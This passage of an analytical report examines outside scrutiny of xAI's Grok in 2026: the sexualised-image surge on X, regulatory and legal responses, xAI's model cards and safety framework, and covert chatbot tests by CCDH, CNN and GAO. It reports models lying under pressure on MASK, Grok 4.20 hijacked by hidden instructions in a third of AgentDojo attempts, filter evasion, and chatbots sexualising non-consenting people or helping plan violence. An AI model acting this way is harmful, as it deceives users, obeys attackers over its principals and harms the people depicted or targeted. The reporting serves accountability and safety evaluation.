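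Some later writers have claimed more than CCDH's data can support. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. CCDH's figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and an image that meets CCDH's definition may not meet the legal one.

These doubts do little to weaken the case against xAI. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) noted that xAI's own acceptable use policy prohibited sexualising children, and CCDH found 101 apparent violations when it checked less than half a per cent of Grok's output. X was also slow to remove these images, 29% of which were still accessible on the site on 15 January. The four counts also exclude everything that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website, which outsiders could not see.

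### X's changes between 3 and 14 January

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January, Grok's account had posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". Grok itself writes the account's replies, so this may not have been a considered statement from the company. X's safety account instead blamed users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would be punished. Indicator, a publication about online deception, noted that this statement focused on child abuse material, although many countries also ban fake intimate images of adults. On 6 January, people could still get Grok to put a woman in a transparent bikini.

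X first restricted the tools on 8 January (9 January in some accounts), when it limited creating and editing images with Grok on X to paying users. The number of images dropped sharply, but paying users could still undress people in images, and Futurism (2026) noted that Grok's website was still producing even more explicit pictures for free. Requiring payment makes abusers easier to trace, because they leave payment details, but it doesn't make Grok refuse any requests.

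The second restriction, late on 14 January, barred Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It applied to all users worldwide, whether or not they paid. X blocked newly generated images of the same kind only in places where they were illegal.

| Date in January 2026 | Pressure from outside | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | French government calls the images "clearly illegal" | |
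| 5 | AI Forensics publishes its count | |
| 7 | Bloomberg publishes Oh's count | |
| 8 or 9 | | Image tools on X limited to paying users |
| 10 and 11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
| 14 | California announces an investigation | Hours later, X announces the block on undressing real people |
| 16 | California orders xAI to stop | |
| 22 | CCDH and The New York Times publish their estimates | |
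| 26 | European Commission opens an investigation | |

### Retests on X and in the chatbot

AI Forensics repeated its measurement on images from 13 and 14 January and found people in minimal attire in fewer than 10% of Grok's pictures on X, down from about half (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026). This is strong evidence that Grok's public behaviour had changed. But X announced its block late on the 14th, so most of these images must have been made earlier. X may have started blocking requests before the announcement, or the limit to paying users may have changed what people asked for.

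A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and the website still made sexual images in private. AI Forensics, working with the magazine WIRED, found that they would depict full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding pictures made with Grok Imagine that seemed to show minors, and it reported them to the French authorities.

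*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a Reuters test of the chatbot itself. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked Grok to alter them, telling it that the person in the photo had not agreed. The reporters had in fact agreed, so the test created no victims, and it showed whether a stated lack of consent changed Grok's response.

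Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests from reporters, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person pictured was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests.

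Grok's compliance rate therefore fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests, a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. X and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked whether they had changed anything between the two rounds. Only seven of the failed requests produced an explanation that the request was inappropriate. In the others, Grok returned an error, did not respond, or drew somebody else, so Reuters could not always tell a refusal from a fault.

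ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined all the identical or near-identical requests from Reuters, so other companies had evidently found a way to block them. But in June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that Gemini, too, had generated one of two test images of a celebrity.

Reuters's results show that X's restriction on the public account did not apply to all uses of Grok. Reuters did not ask for nudity or explicit sex acts, so it did not test whether Grok would make images that break the main American law on the subject.

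### Blocks, investigations and lawsuits

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia the next day. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X described new safety measures to them. Both governments could act within a fortnight of the surge partly because neither had to prove a breach of the law in court first.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X and xAI urgently in early January and opened a formal investigation of X about a week later. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

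By October, Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Ofcom had found some users could still see pornography on X without proving their age, and that X had since changed its systems to block this. Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints. The change to X's systems is a clear result for the regulator, but it affects who can view pornography on X, not what Grok will generate.

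The European Commission opened its investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. X had published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that none of them assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough connected to it. The Commission has not yet ruled on this. Her argument also matters for other cases, because if a platform may leave out its own chatbot, it could leave out many other parts of its service.

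The Commission approved an action plan from X in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026), but its Grok investigation was still open on 3 December. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule when it had not yet enforced the old one. Neither the Commission nor Ofcom is known to have issued a fine over the Grok images.

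French ministers reported X to prosecutors at the start of January, and investigators searched its Paris offices in February. By March the prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites.

In the United States, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a formal demand two days after opening an investigation. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) announced the demand on 16 January, and xAI had five days to respond, according to ConsumerAffairs' *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse*. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Bonta acknowledged xAI had taken steps in the previous few days. No later lawsuit by California over the images is known. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual,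 Sexually Explicit* describes a separate joint demand by other attorneys general.

Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that Musk's companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to a product that lagged behind its rivals. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe.

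The company, by then a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceX Super Intelligence, called such images "abhorrent". It said that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it suspends accounts and notifies the police. Reuters' results are hard to reconcile with this account, because its reporters got the images simply by asking for them, even though they told Grok that the person objected.

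People depicted in the images have sued as well. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports a class action filed in California on 23 January. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, also sued xAI that month over explicit deepfakes of her. xAI sued her in return, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring the case in Texas.

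Vergnolle cites accusations in a lawsuit that xAI trained Grok on child abuse material. Nobody outside the company can check this from Grok's pictures, but a court could order xAI to produce its training records. Vergnolle also reports that leaked internal documents obtained by The Washington Post indicated that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, which supports the AI Safety Index panel's doubts about the team.

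### What pushed X to act

X introduced the limit to paying users after a week of complaints from France, India, Britain and others, and after the first two independent counts. It was a poor response to what they had found, because Grok would still undress people for users who paid.

The block of 14 January passes more of the five checks. It came after the findings and addressed exactly what outsiders had complained about. AI Forensics measured the same account before and after the block, so this is one of the few cases in which the original assessor published a retest. The retest can't separate the block's effect from that of earlier changes, but later observations by Conger and colleagues suggest that the block itself mostly worked on X.

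X did not credit any outsider for the block, and spoke instead of its commitment to safety and "zero tolerance" for child exploitation. But it blocked newly generated images only where they were illegal, which shows that it was responding at least partly to the law.

X had commercial reasons to keep the feature, and would probably have kept it for longer if governments had not intervened. On 6 January, X's head of product reported the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. Musk published or shared at least 30 posts celebrating Grok's growth and features on 7 and 8 January, according to Indicator. Campaigners had urged Apple and Google to act against X and Grok, but neither had removed Grok from its app store.

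It is harder to tell which government influenced X most. California announced its investigation only hours before X's worldwide block, which probably took longer than that to design and install. Indonesia and Malaysia had already cut off access, and Ofcom had opened a case that could end in a very large fine. Any of these actions could have been decisive, or X may have responded to all of them together.

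CCDH published its estimate eight days after the second restriction, so it cannot have caused either one. The New York Times estimate and the Commission's formal investigation also came too late. AI Forensics and Oh published early enough to have had some influence, but France had complained before either of them. Officials could see that Grok was undressing people without a count, because the pictures were public. The counts showed how common this was, which would help a regulator decide how large a fine to impose.

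X also restricted Grok most where outsiders could see the results. Its block covered Grok's public account, but the chatbot was still complying with most of Reuters' requests two weeks later.

### The lawsuit and the visa case

X had sued CCDH in July 2023, after CCDH published research showing a rise in hate speech on the platform since Musk bought it. X argued that CCDH had broken its terms of service by collecting posts automatically and had improperly used another company's access to X's data. It also accused CCDH of selecting posts to scare off advertisers, and claimed tens of millions of dollars in losses. CCDH replied that X was trying to silence a critic.

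Federal judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that X had sued to punish CCDH for its speech. X appealed, and the appeal was still pending when CCDH published its Grok estimate in January 2026. The ruling was good news for researchers, but CCDH had to pay for a defence, and a smaller group might have withdrawn its work after the first letter from X's lawyers.

Separately, on 23 December 2025, the US State Department announced visa restrictions on five Europeans, including CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed. Ahmed is a British citizen and a permanent resident of the United States. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of organising efforts to make American platforms censor American opinions. Ahmed sued, arguing that the government was punishing him for lawful speech. On 25 December a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him, without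 deciding whether it could eventually deport him.

Both actions began before CCDH had studied Grok's images, so neither was retaliation for that work. They could still discourage similar research. A group that counts images on X now has to consider that X might sue over how it collected them, and that any foreign staff living in the United States could lose the right to stay.

X can also obstruct researchers without going to court. Oliver Marsh, head of technology research at the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch, writes that X blocked the group's research into AI-generated sexual images on the site. His *Sexualized images on X* argues that the problem goes well beyond Grok. The New York Times got its totals from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts from X, and Engadget was told that many such companies get reliable data through X's own API. Outsiders who count images this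 way therefore depend partly on access that X controls.

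## xAI's safety reports and government testing agreement, September 2025 to late 2026

Outside assessments of Grok depend partly on what xAI discloses, and xAI began disclosing more in September 2025. It had published Grok 4's model card six weeks after releasing the model, but over the following year it published at least five more cards and rewrote its safety framework. In May 2026 it agreed to let CAISI test its models before release. Some of the results xAI published were unflattering, which makes the cards more useful as evidence. But more reporting does not necessarily mean that xAI became more careful, and a former xAI engineer alleges that management resisted safety work throughout 2025.

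### Five model cards in eleven months

The first of the five was xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), which covers a cheaper, faster variant of Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) followed in November, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April. SpaceX had bought xAI by then, and the last two reports, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), use the company's new trading name.

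| | Grok 4 Fast | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of card | 19 Sept 2025 | 17 Nov 2025 | 7 April 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 12 Aug 2026 |
| Model already public? | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practical virology (VCT) | 54.5% | 61% | 54% | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| Hacking | CyBench: 30% | CyBench: 39% | CyBench: 53% | CyberGym: 80.4% | CyberGym: 79.7% |
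| Harmful chat requests answered | 0% | 5% to 7% | 0% | 1.1% | 0.93% |
| Agent hijacking succeeded (AgentDojo) | 0% to 3% | 1% to 5% | 33% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Lied under pressure (MASK) | 47% to 63% | 46% to 49% | 27% | 0.67% (new grading) | 1.9% (new grading) |
| Outside safety testing | None reported | None reported | Unnamed testers | None reported | Unnamed testers, Scale AI |
| Score that would stop a release | None given | None given | None given | None given | None given |

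The ranges cover versions of a model with and without step-by-step reasoning. xAI measured virology and hacking skills with safeguards removed.

xAI gave no release dates in the cards. In the last four it described the model as already available, so it published them on launch day at the earliest. Grok 4.5 and 4.6 went first to developers and businesses, and xAI planned to add them to its consumer apps and to X later. Their results therefore don't describe the Grok that most people were using that summer.

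All five models scored more than twice the expert virologists' 22% on VCT. xAI added the questions with images in 2026, so its 2025 and 2026 scores aren't strictly comparable. The company still relied on safeguards to keep people from misusing the information its models could provide.

Some of the evidence for those safeguards was weaker than it had looked. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI found that it had run the refusal test for its earlier cards on English prompts only, though it had reported that Grok 4 answered almost 0% of harmful requests across six languages. With all six included, Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7%. xAI deserves credit for admitting the mistake, which nobody outside the company could have found because the test is private.

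xAI also became more open about revising its cards. In August 2025 it had removed UK AISI's name from the Grok 4 card without announcing the change. When it revised the Grok 4.6 card after five days, it added a list of changes, including corrected results for honesty, self-harm and hacking requests. It did not print the old figures, so a reader of the new version can't tell how large the errors were.

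In other ways the 2026 cards were worse than the earlier ones. xAI wrote in the Grok 4.5 card that the card's primary purpose was to detail the model's capabilities, and the safety results start on page 19, after the scores for coding, engineering, office work and search.

### The hijacking test that disappeared

The worst safety result in any of the cards is Grok 4.20's score on AgentDojo, the public hijacking test that CAISI had used on DeepSeek. Attackers' hidden instructions hijacked Grok 4.20 in 33% of attempts, up from 2% for Grok 4 and at most 5% for Grok 4.1. Grok 4.20 also complied with 30% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, about twice Grok 4's rate. xAI did not explain either result. Under the table, it wrote that safety training had greatly improved the system's resistance to attack, almost the same sentence it had used for Grok 4.1.

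One possible cause appears elsewhere in the card. xAI had trained Grok 4.20 to follow the system prompt more closely, and found that this made it more likely to obey system prompts that encouraged misuse. Its rate of cooperation in those tests was 32%, up from 16% for Grok 4. A model that follows instructions more readily might also follow an attacker's instructions, though xAI did not make that connection.

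xAI reported neither test for Grok 4.5 or 4.6. It may have considered them outdated, since developers had been able to train against both since 2024. But it reported no other hijacking test in their place, and it was selling these two models as agents that could work for long periods on a customer's files. A business that wanted to know whether a stranger's email could take over its Grok agent had less information in August 2026 than in April.

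### Limits that did not stop a release

On 30 December 2025 xAI updated its safety document and renamed it the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (xAI, 2025). The framework kept the two limits xAI had set in August, which were answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries and lying on fewer than half the questions in MASK.

xAI had already released a model that exceeded its honesty limit. Grok 4 Fast lied on 63% of the questions with reasoning switched off, though it met the limit with reasoning on, when it lied on 47%. xAI found that adding a short instruction to be truthful cut the rates to 54% without reasoning and 21% with it. The company left this instruction out of the system prompt it deployed and recommended that developers who cared about truthfulness add one themselves.

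Grok 4.1's rate with reasoning was 49%, just under the limit. MASK has 1,000 questions, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could have been half or more.

For Grok 4.5, xAI changed the grading so that a false statement no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role, and the reported rate of lies fell to 0.67%. The change is defensible, because an actor reading a villain's lines isn't lying. But xAI did not publish a score under the old grading, so readers can't tell how much more honest the model had become, or whether it met the limit as written. xAI also described the new score as an indicator for release "rather than a pass/fail result".

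xAI does not identify a result for the 1-in-20 limit in any of the five cards. The closest is a test of Grok 4.1's input filter, which missed 3% of direct biology requests and no direct chemistry requests. When xAI added text designed to fool the filter, it missed 20% of biology requests and 12% of chemistry requests. The whole system would have done better than the filter alone if the model refused some of the requests the filter missed. xAI does not specify in the framework whether the limit applies to people trying to get around the safeguards, who are the people xAI most needs to stop.

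In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI says the model scored below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. The December framework has no such thresholds. xAI may have added them in a later version or kept them internally, but the card doesn't state them, so readers can't check the claim against the model's 67.4% on VCT.

The framework also leaves xAI a way around its own limits. Under the framework, the expected benefits of some types of release may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. The example given, releasing a model with dangerous hacking skills only to trusted defenders, is reasonable, but the wording is not restricted to such cases.

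### Outside testers, mostly unnamed

xAI reported outside safety testing in two of the five cards. Before releasing Grok 4.20, it gave an early version to evaluators who attacked its refusals and looked for deception and scheming. For Grok 4.6, it gave evaluators a version without restrictions, and wrote that they had confirmed its own findings on hacking. It named neither group and published no results from them. Readers therefore can't ask the testers how long they had, what they failed to test, or whether they agree with xAI's summary. The one named safety tester was Scale AI, a data company, which ran a test of radiological and nuclear requests on Grok 4.6. The model handled 97.9% correctly.

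LatchBio published more informative results on 1 September from its own tests of Grok 4.6, which xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) describes. LatchBio gave the model 46 tasks that looked like ordinary research but had a hazard hidden in the data or behind a misleading file name, along with routine biology tasks that it should complete. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. It was the only model tested to score above 50% on both.

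This is a good result for xAI compared with its competitors, but it is much lower than the 100% refusal rate in the model card, which comes from one of xAI's own tests of Grok 4.6 on dangerous biology queries. Both figures can be right, because a written request is easier to recognise than a hazard hidden in a data file. Still, someone who relied on the card alone would not have guessed that the model would carry out about four in ten disguised tasks. With only 46 tasks, the true rate could be more than ten percentage points higher or lower.

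xAI publicised this outside test, in which its model came first. It is not known to have responded publicly to those in which Grok did badly, such as Reuters' test of image requests.

### The CAISI agreement of 5 May 2026

xAI signed its agreement with CAISI on the same day as Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so it was part of a wider expansion of government testing and not a response to xAI's record in particular. It covers evaluation before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. NIST added that staff from other parts of government may take part and that testing can happen in classified settings. The agreements are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements". NIST's announcement mentions no power to delay a release, no duty on xAI to fix what CAISI finds, and no commitment to publish.

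Less is known about xAI's part than about Google DeepMind's or Microsoft's. Google DeepMind said it would provide its proprietary models and data, and Microsoft said it would help build shared datasets and methods, according to Rozen and Godoy's *What we know about US stress tests*. xAI did not immediately reply to their questions. xAI had worked with NIST before, since its December framework credits NIST, along with RAND and SecureBio, with helping to identify the steps in weapon-making that its filters should block.

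CAISI is not known to have published a result for any Grok model. xAI released Grok 4.5 and 4.6 after signing the agreement, but does not mention CAISI in either model card. CAISI may have been one of the unnamed testers of Grok 4.6, or it may have tested the models and kept the results private.

The public knows far more about CAISI's view of DeepSeek, which has no known agreement with CAISI, than about its view of xAI. CAISI gets deeper access to American partners, including to their unreleased models, but outsiders see less of what it finds. That may be a reasonable trade-off if xAI fixes the problems CAISI reports, but outsiders can't tell whether it does without published results.

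### Devin Kim's allegations

Devin Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and built the software the company used to collect training data. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who was then his supervisor, fired him on 15 September 2025. Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court in June 2026 for retaliation and wrongful dismissal. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, set out his account in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026).

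Kim alleges that he began complaining in December 2024 that xAI was putting too little into safety, and warned in January 2025 that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons. In July 2025 he proposed stronger tests for biological risk and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. According to the complaint, Ba called AI safety "useless", said that AI would "kill us all anyway", and resisted adding guardrails to Grok 4 before its release. After the antisemitic posts that month, Kim moved to the safety team full-time.

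At xAI, Kim worked with Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, on a study of political and racial bias in Grok. Kim says he found that the latest model systematically discriminated against some racial groups, and that he sent a written report to the legal department in August. He briefed Musk on 12 September. Ba fired him three days later, shortly before he was due to present the work to xAI's leaders. Kim says that Hendrycks objected by phone during the meeting, and that most of the safety team later left.

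The complaint presents only Kim's side, using facts his lawyers chose to help him. He wants damages, including for shares he lost when he was dismissed. His most important supporting witness, Hendrycks, is also now a colleague, since Kim is president of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that Hendrycks directs. But Kim describes Musk as wanting proper testing, and blames Ba for ignoring Musk's instructions.

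xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment on the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). No ruling, settlement or detailed reply from the companies is known.

Kim repeated his main allegations to the New York City Council in October. The council had called AI companies to a hearing on the 5th, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to testify. Stan (2026) reported in *'These firms owe it to the public'* that the council had to subpoena SpaceXAI. The company still missed that hearing but testified at a second one on the 16th, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026). Missing the first hearing was a clearer case of non-cooperation than not answering a reporter's email, because the company had received a legal demand.

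When council members asked about Kim's dismissal, SpaceX's witness, a government relations manager, said she did not know about it. Kang (2026) reports in *xAI Safety* that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, told journalists afterwards that she believed the witness was lying under oath. Menin is not known to have offered proof, and a manager in that job might not have known the details of a dismissal at a subsidiary a year earlier. But the lawsuit had been public for four months, so SpaceX could easily have prepared her or sent someone who knew about the dismissal. Carmen De La Rosa, chair of the council's technology committee, complained that the company could not answer basic questions (The Riverdale Press, *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions,’* 2026).

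### What an insider can add

Testing Grok can show that it gives dangerous advice, but not whether managers knew beforehand. If Kim is right, xAI's leaders had heard specific warnings about weapons six months before the anonymous LessWrong tester got Grok 4 to help with them. The July 2025 launch would then have been a deliberate choice, not an oversight. xAI had called the faulty instructions behind the "MechaHitler" posts outdated code. Kim says the company wrote those clumsy instructions to counter a supposed political bias, when it should have retrained the model.

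The complaint is also relevant to Hendrycks's claim that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Kim's July 2025 proposal for "stronger" biological tests suggests that xAI already had some, which supports Hendrycks's claim, but also that Kim thought they were inadequate.

Four days after Kim's dismissal, xAI reported that Grok 4 Fast scored 0.79 for political bias with reasoning and 0.89 without, on a scale where 1 means significant bias in every pair of answers. The company was therefore measuring a serious political slant at about the time he says he was warning of one. xAI left political bias out of the next two cards, reported 20.4% on a differently described test for Grok 4.5, and left it out again for Grok 4.6. It reported no test for racial discrimination in any of the five cards. An outsider could run such a test, but only a witness or a court order could establish what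 Kim's report contained and who read it.

### How much xAI's practice changed

xAI clearly did some new safety work after August 2025. It built a stronger input filter for Grok 4.1. For Grok 4.20 it penalised deception and other harmful tendencies during training, and the MASK rate fell from Grok 4's 43% to 27% on what it called a modified version of the test. It also used an automated tool to put the model in tempting situations, such as one where its operator planned to flood a village, and recorded how often it acted against the people in charge. Careful testing of this kind takes skilled staff, so if most of the safety team had left by then, xAI must have replaced some of them. LatchBio's results are the best outside evidence that the work on biology made a difference.

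Other evidence suggests the opposite. Hijacking became much easier before xAI stopped reporting it. Grok 4.5 answered 1.5% of harmful requests on StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test, and Grok 4.6 answered 3.9%, even as the rate on xAI's own set of jailbreaks fell almost to zero. In September 2025 xAI said its filters covered "all product surfaces", but by August 2026 it claimed them only for "some deployment surfaces". The card doesn't make clear whether xAI reduced its filtering or only described it more loosely.

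The monitoring described in xAI's framework worked badly in practice. xAI presented Grok's public replies on X as a way to spot risks and respond rapidly. The day after the date on the framework, requests for sexualised images surged, and X took two weeks to block them. xAI did not break a promise in the framework, which is mainly about catastrophic risks, but the problem was very visible on the platform xAI said it was watching.

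On balance, xAI's reporting changed more than its safety practices. Within months, the company went from publishing no model cards to publishing them regularly. Its safeguards improved in biology, worsened or became harder to judge for agents, and were still missing for images at the end of 2025.

### Brussels, Sacramento and the customers

xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice at the end of July 2025, days before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect. The chapter commits companies to assess the most serious risks, set criteria for accepting them, and send the EU's AI Office a report before putting a model on the market. They have to publish summaries only where this helps to deal with the risks. The code therefore required xAI to do the work but gave it some choice about publishing. Once a company has written a report for regulators,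 though, a public card costs little extra.

The dates fit well, since xAI published its first Grok 4 card and final framework three weeks after signing, and Grok 4 Fast's card a month after that. Kim's complaint adds a more direct link by alleging that in August 2025 Ba misdescribed aspects of xAI's new coding model to avoid testing that EU rules required, until Musk intervened. If this is true, the rules were forcing xAI to test a model that one of its leaders wanted to release untested.

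California's SB 53 can't have prompted those first cards, because the governor signed it only at the end of September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Two days before the law took effect, xAI updated its framework, said that it complied with the law, and copied the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also attached a statement about training data that another California law required.

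The law also explains new details in the Grok 4.20 card, the first of the five after it took effect. SB 53 requires a model's languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, a way to contact the developer, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. xAI included all of this in April, whereas the Grok 4.1 card had only a brief account of where the model was available. The law also requires a company to follow its own framework, which may have encouraged xAI to promise little in the December text, much of which covers what the company "may" do.

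Customers may have influenced the summer cards, which include pages of results for legal work, spreadsheets and engineering. Businesses and government agencies might ask for safety information before buying. But no known contract required xAI to publish a card, and buyers' interests would not explain why the framework appeared two days before a legal deadline. The CAISI agreement came later, after three of the five cards.

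xAI did not name any outside criticism as a reason for the framework or the cards. Critics may still have influenced what went into them. Zach Stein-Perlman had complained in September 2025 that xAI reported no attempts to break its safeguards, and in the next card, for Grok 4.1, it published the filter's failure rates under attack. That change came after the criticism and matched it closely. But the EU code also expects companies to test their safeguards against attack, so xAI had a reason to do this work whether or not anyone there had read him.

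## Covert tests of consumer chatbots, 2026

A covert tester opens an ordinary account, poses as a customer, and tells the company afterwards, if at all. The tester does not depend on what xAI puts in its model cards or what CAISI decides to publish.

Covert testing can make sense even when a company is willing to help. A company that knows a test is coming can prepare for it, for example by blocking the subjects it expects to come up. It may also, without any bad intent, give testers something different from what it sells. OpenAI, for example, spared UK AISI the account bans a real attacker would have faced. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, did face suspensions when it tested chatbots covertly in 2026.

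GAO had earlier studied AI companies openly, by interviewing several leading developers and reading their model cards and white papers. That work could show what the companies said they did, but GAO had to use the products to find out how well the safeguards worked.

Secrecy has a price, though, because the company can't point out a misunderstanding while the test is running.

Covert testers can also test every company the same way. Anthropic answers many questions from outsiders and DeepSeek very few, but anyone with accounts on both companies' chatbots can send them the same requests. The results therefore give some idea of whether companies that cooperate with outsiders sell safer products.

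### Ten chatbots and a simulated teenager

In November and December 2025, shortly before it counted Grok's sexualised images, CCDH worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots, which did not include Grok. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland. They wrote 18 scenarios, nine for each country, about school attacks, assassinations and bombings with political or religious motives, as Hart reported in *Chatbots encouraged ‘teens’ to plan shootings in study*.

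Each conversation had four prompts, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*. The first two suggested that the user had violence in mind, and the last two asked for practical help, such as information about a place or a weapon. The researchers ran each conversation twice, so the two requests for help in each of 18 scenarios produced 72 answers per chatbot and 720 in all.

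They published the results on 11 March 2026. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their answers.

| Chatbot | Share of answers that helped | Company's reply to reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | Not known |
| Meta AI | 97% | It had taken steps to fix the problem |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 61% | It had since introduced new models |
| Gemini (Google) | More than half | It had since introduced new models |
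| Copilot (Microsoft) | More than half | New safety features had improved the answers |
| Character.AI | More than half | Its chats are fictional and carry disclaimers |
| DeepSeek | More than half | Not known |
| Replika | More than half | Not known |
| My AI (Snapchat) | Less than half | Not known |
| Claude (Anthropic) | At most 32% | Not known |

The figures for Perplexity and Meta AI come from IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, and the figure for ChatGPT comes from Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks*. The figure for Claude is derived from Gizmodo's report that Claude refused 49 of 72 requests.

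The researchers also recorded whether each chatbot tried to talk the user out of violence. On average the chatbots did so in 12% of answers, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, but Claude did so in 76%, which implies an average of about 5% for the other nine. My AI mostly refused to help, but it was among three chatbots that offered no meaningful discouragement, according to the news site CTech. Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases and also helped with planning in six of them.

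Many of the final requests would have been harmless on their own. A new pupil might want a map of a school, and a hunter might ask about rifles. The test therefore measured whether a chatbot connected a request with the user's messages from a minute earlier, more than whether it had dangerous knowledge. In one refusal, Claude said it was worried by the pattern of the user's questions.

GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reported that Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, argued that the requests should have met with "an immediate and total refusal". This is reasonable when a 13-year-old has just hinted at revenge. But every scenario involved a user with violent interests, so a chatbot that refused all questions about maps and weapons would have got a perfect score. LatchBio dealt with this problem in its test of Grok 4.6 by mixing routine biology tasks with the hazardous ones.

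The sample was also small, and Gizmodo considered the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. ChatGPT's 61% is based on 72 answers, which gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because answers to the same scenario tend to be similar. ChatGPT's true rate could easily be below half, which would change the "eight in ten" finding to seven in ten. The gap between Claude and Perplexity is much too wide to be explained by chance.

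CCDH later described the result more loosely. When Ahmed testified to the New York City Council in October, the group summarized it as 8 in 10 chatbots having helped to plan violent attacks, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), and left out the threshold of half the answers. Readers could infer that the other two never helped, although Claude failed to refuse 23 times. CCDH had a reason to keep the message simple, because it asked supporters for donations in the same announcement.

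Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, got a broadly similar result that month. Three in five AI models failed its safety test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

### GAO's four attack plans

GAO's investigators set themselves a harder task. They tried to get a complete attack plan from a chatbot, and kept going when it refused.

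GAO chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok because usage statistics showed they were the four most popular platforms as of April 2026. After talking with experts, it chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to damage the economy. It then randomly assigned each platform one scenario and a letter from A to D, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The tests took place in May, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), and GAO released its findings on 18 November.

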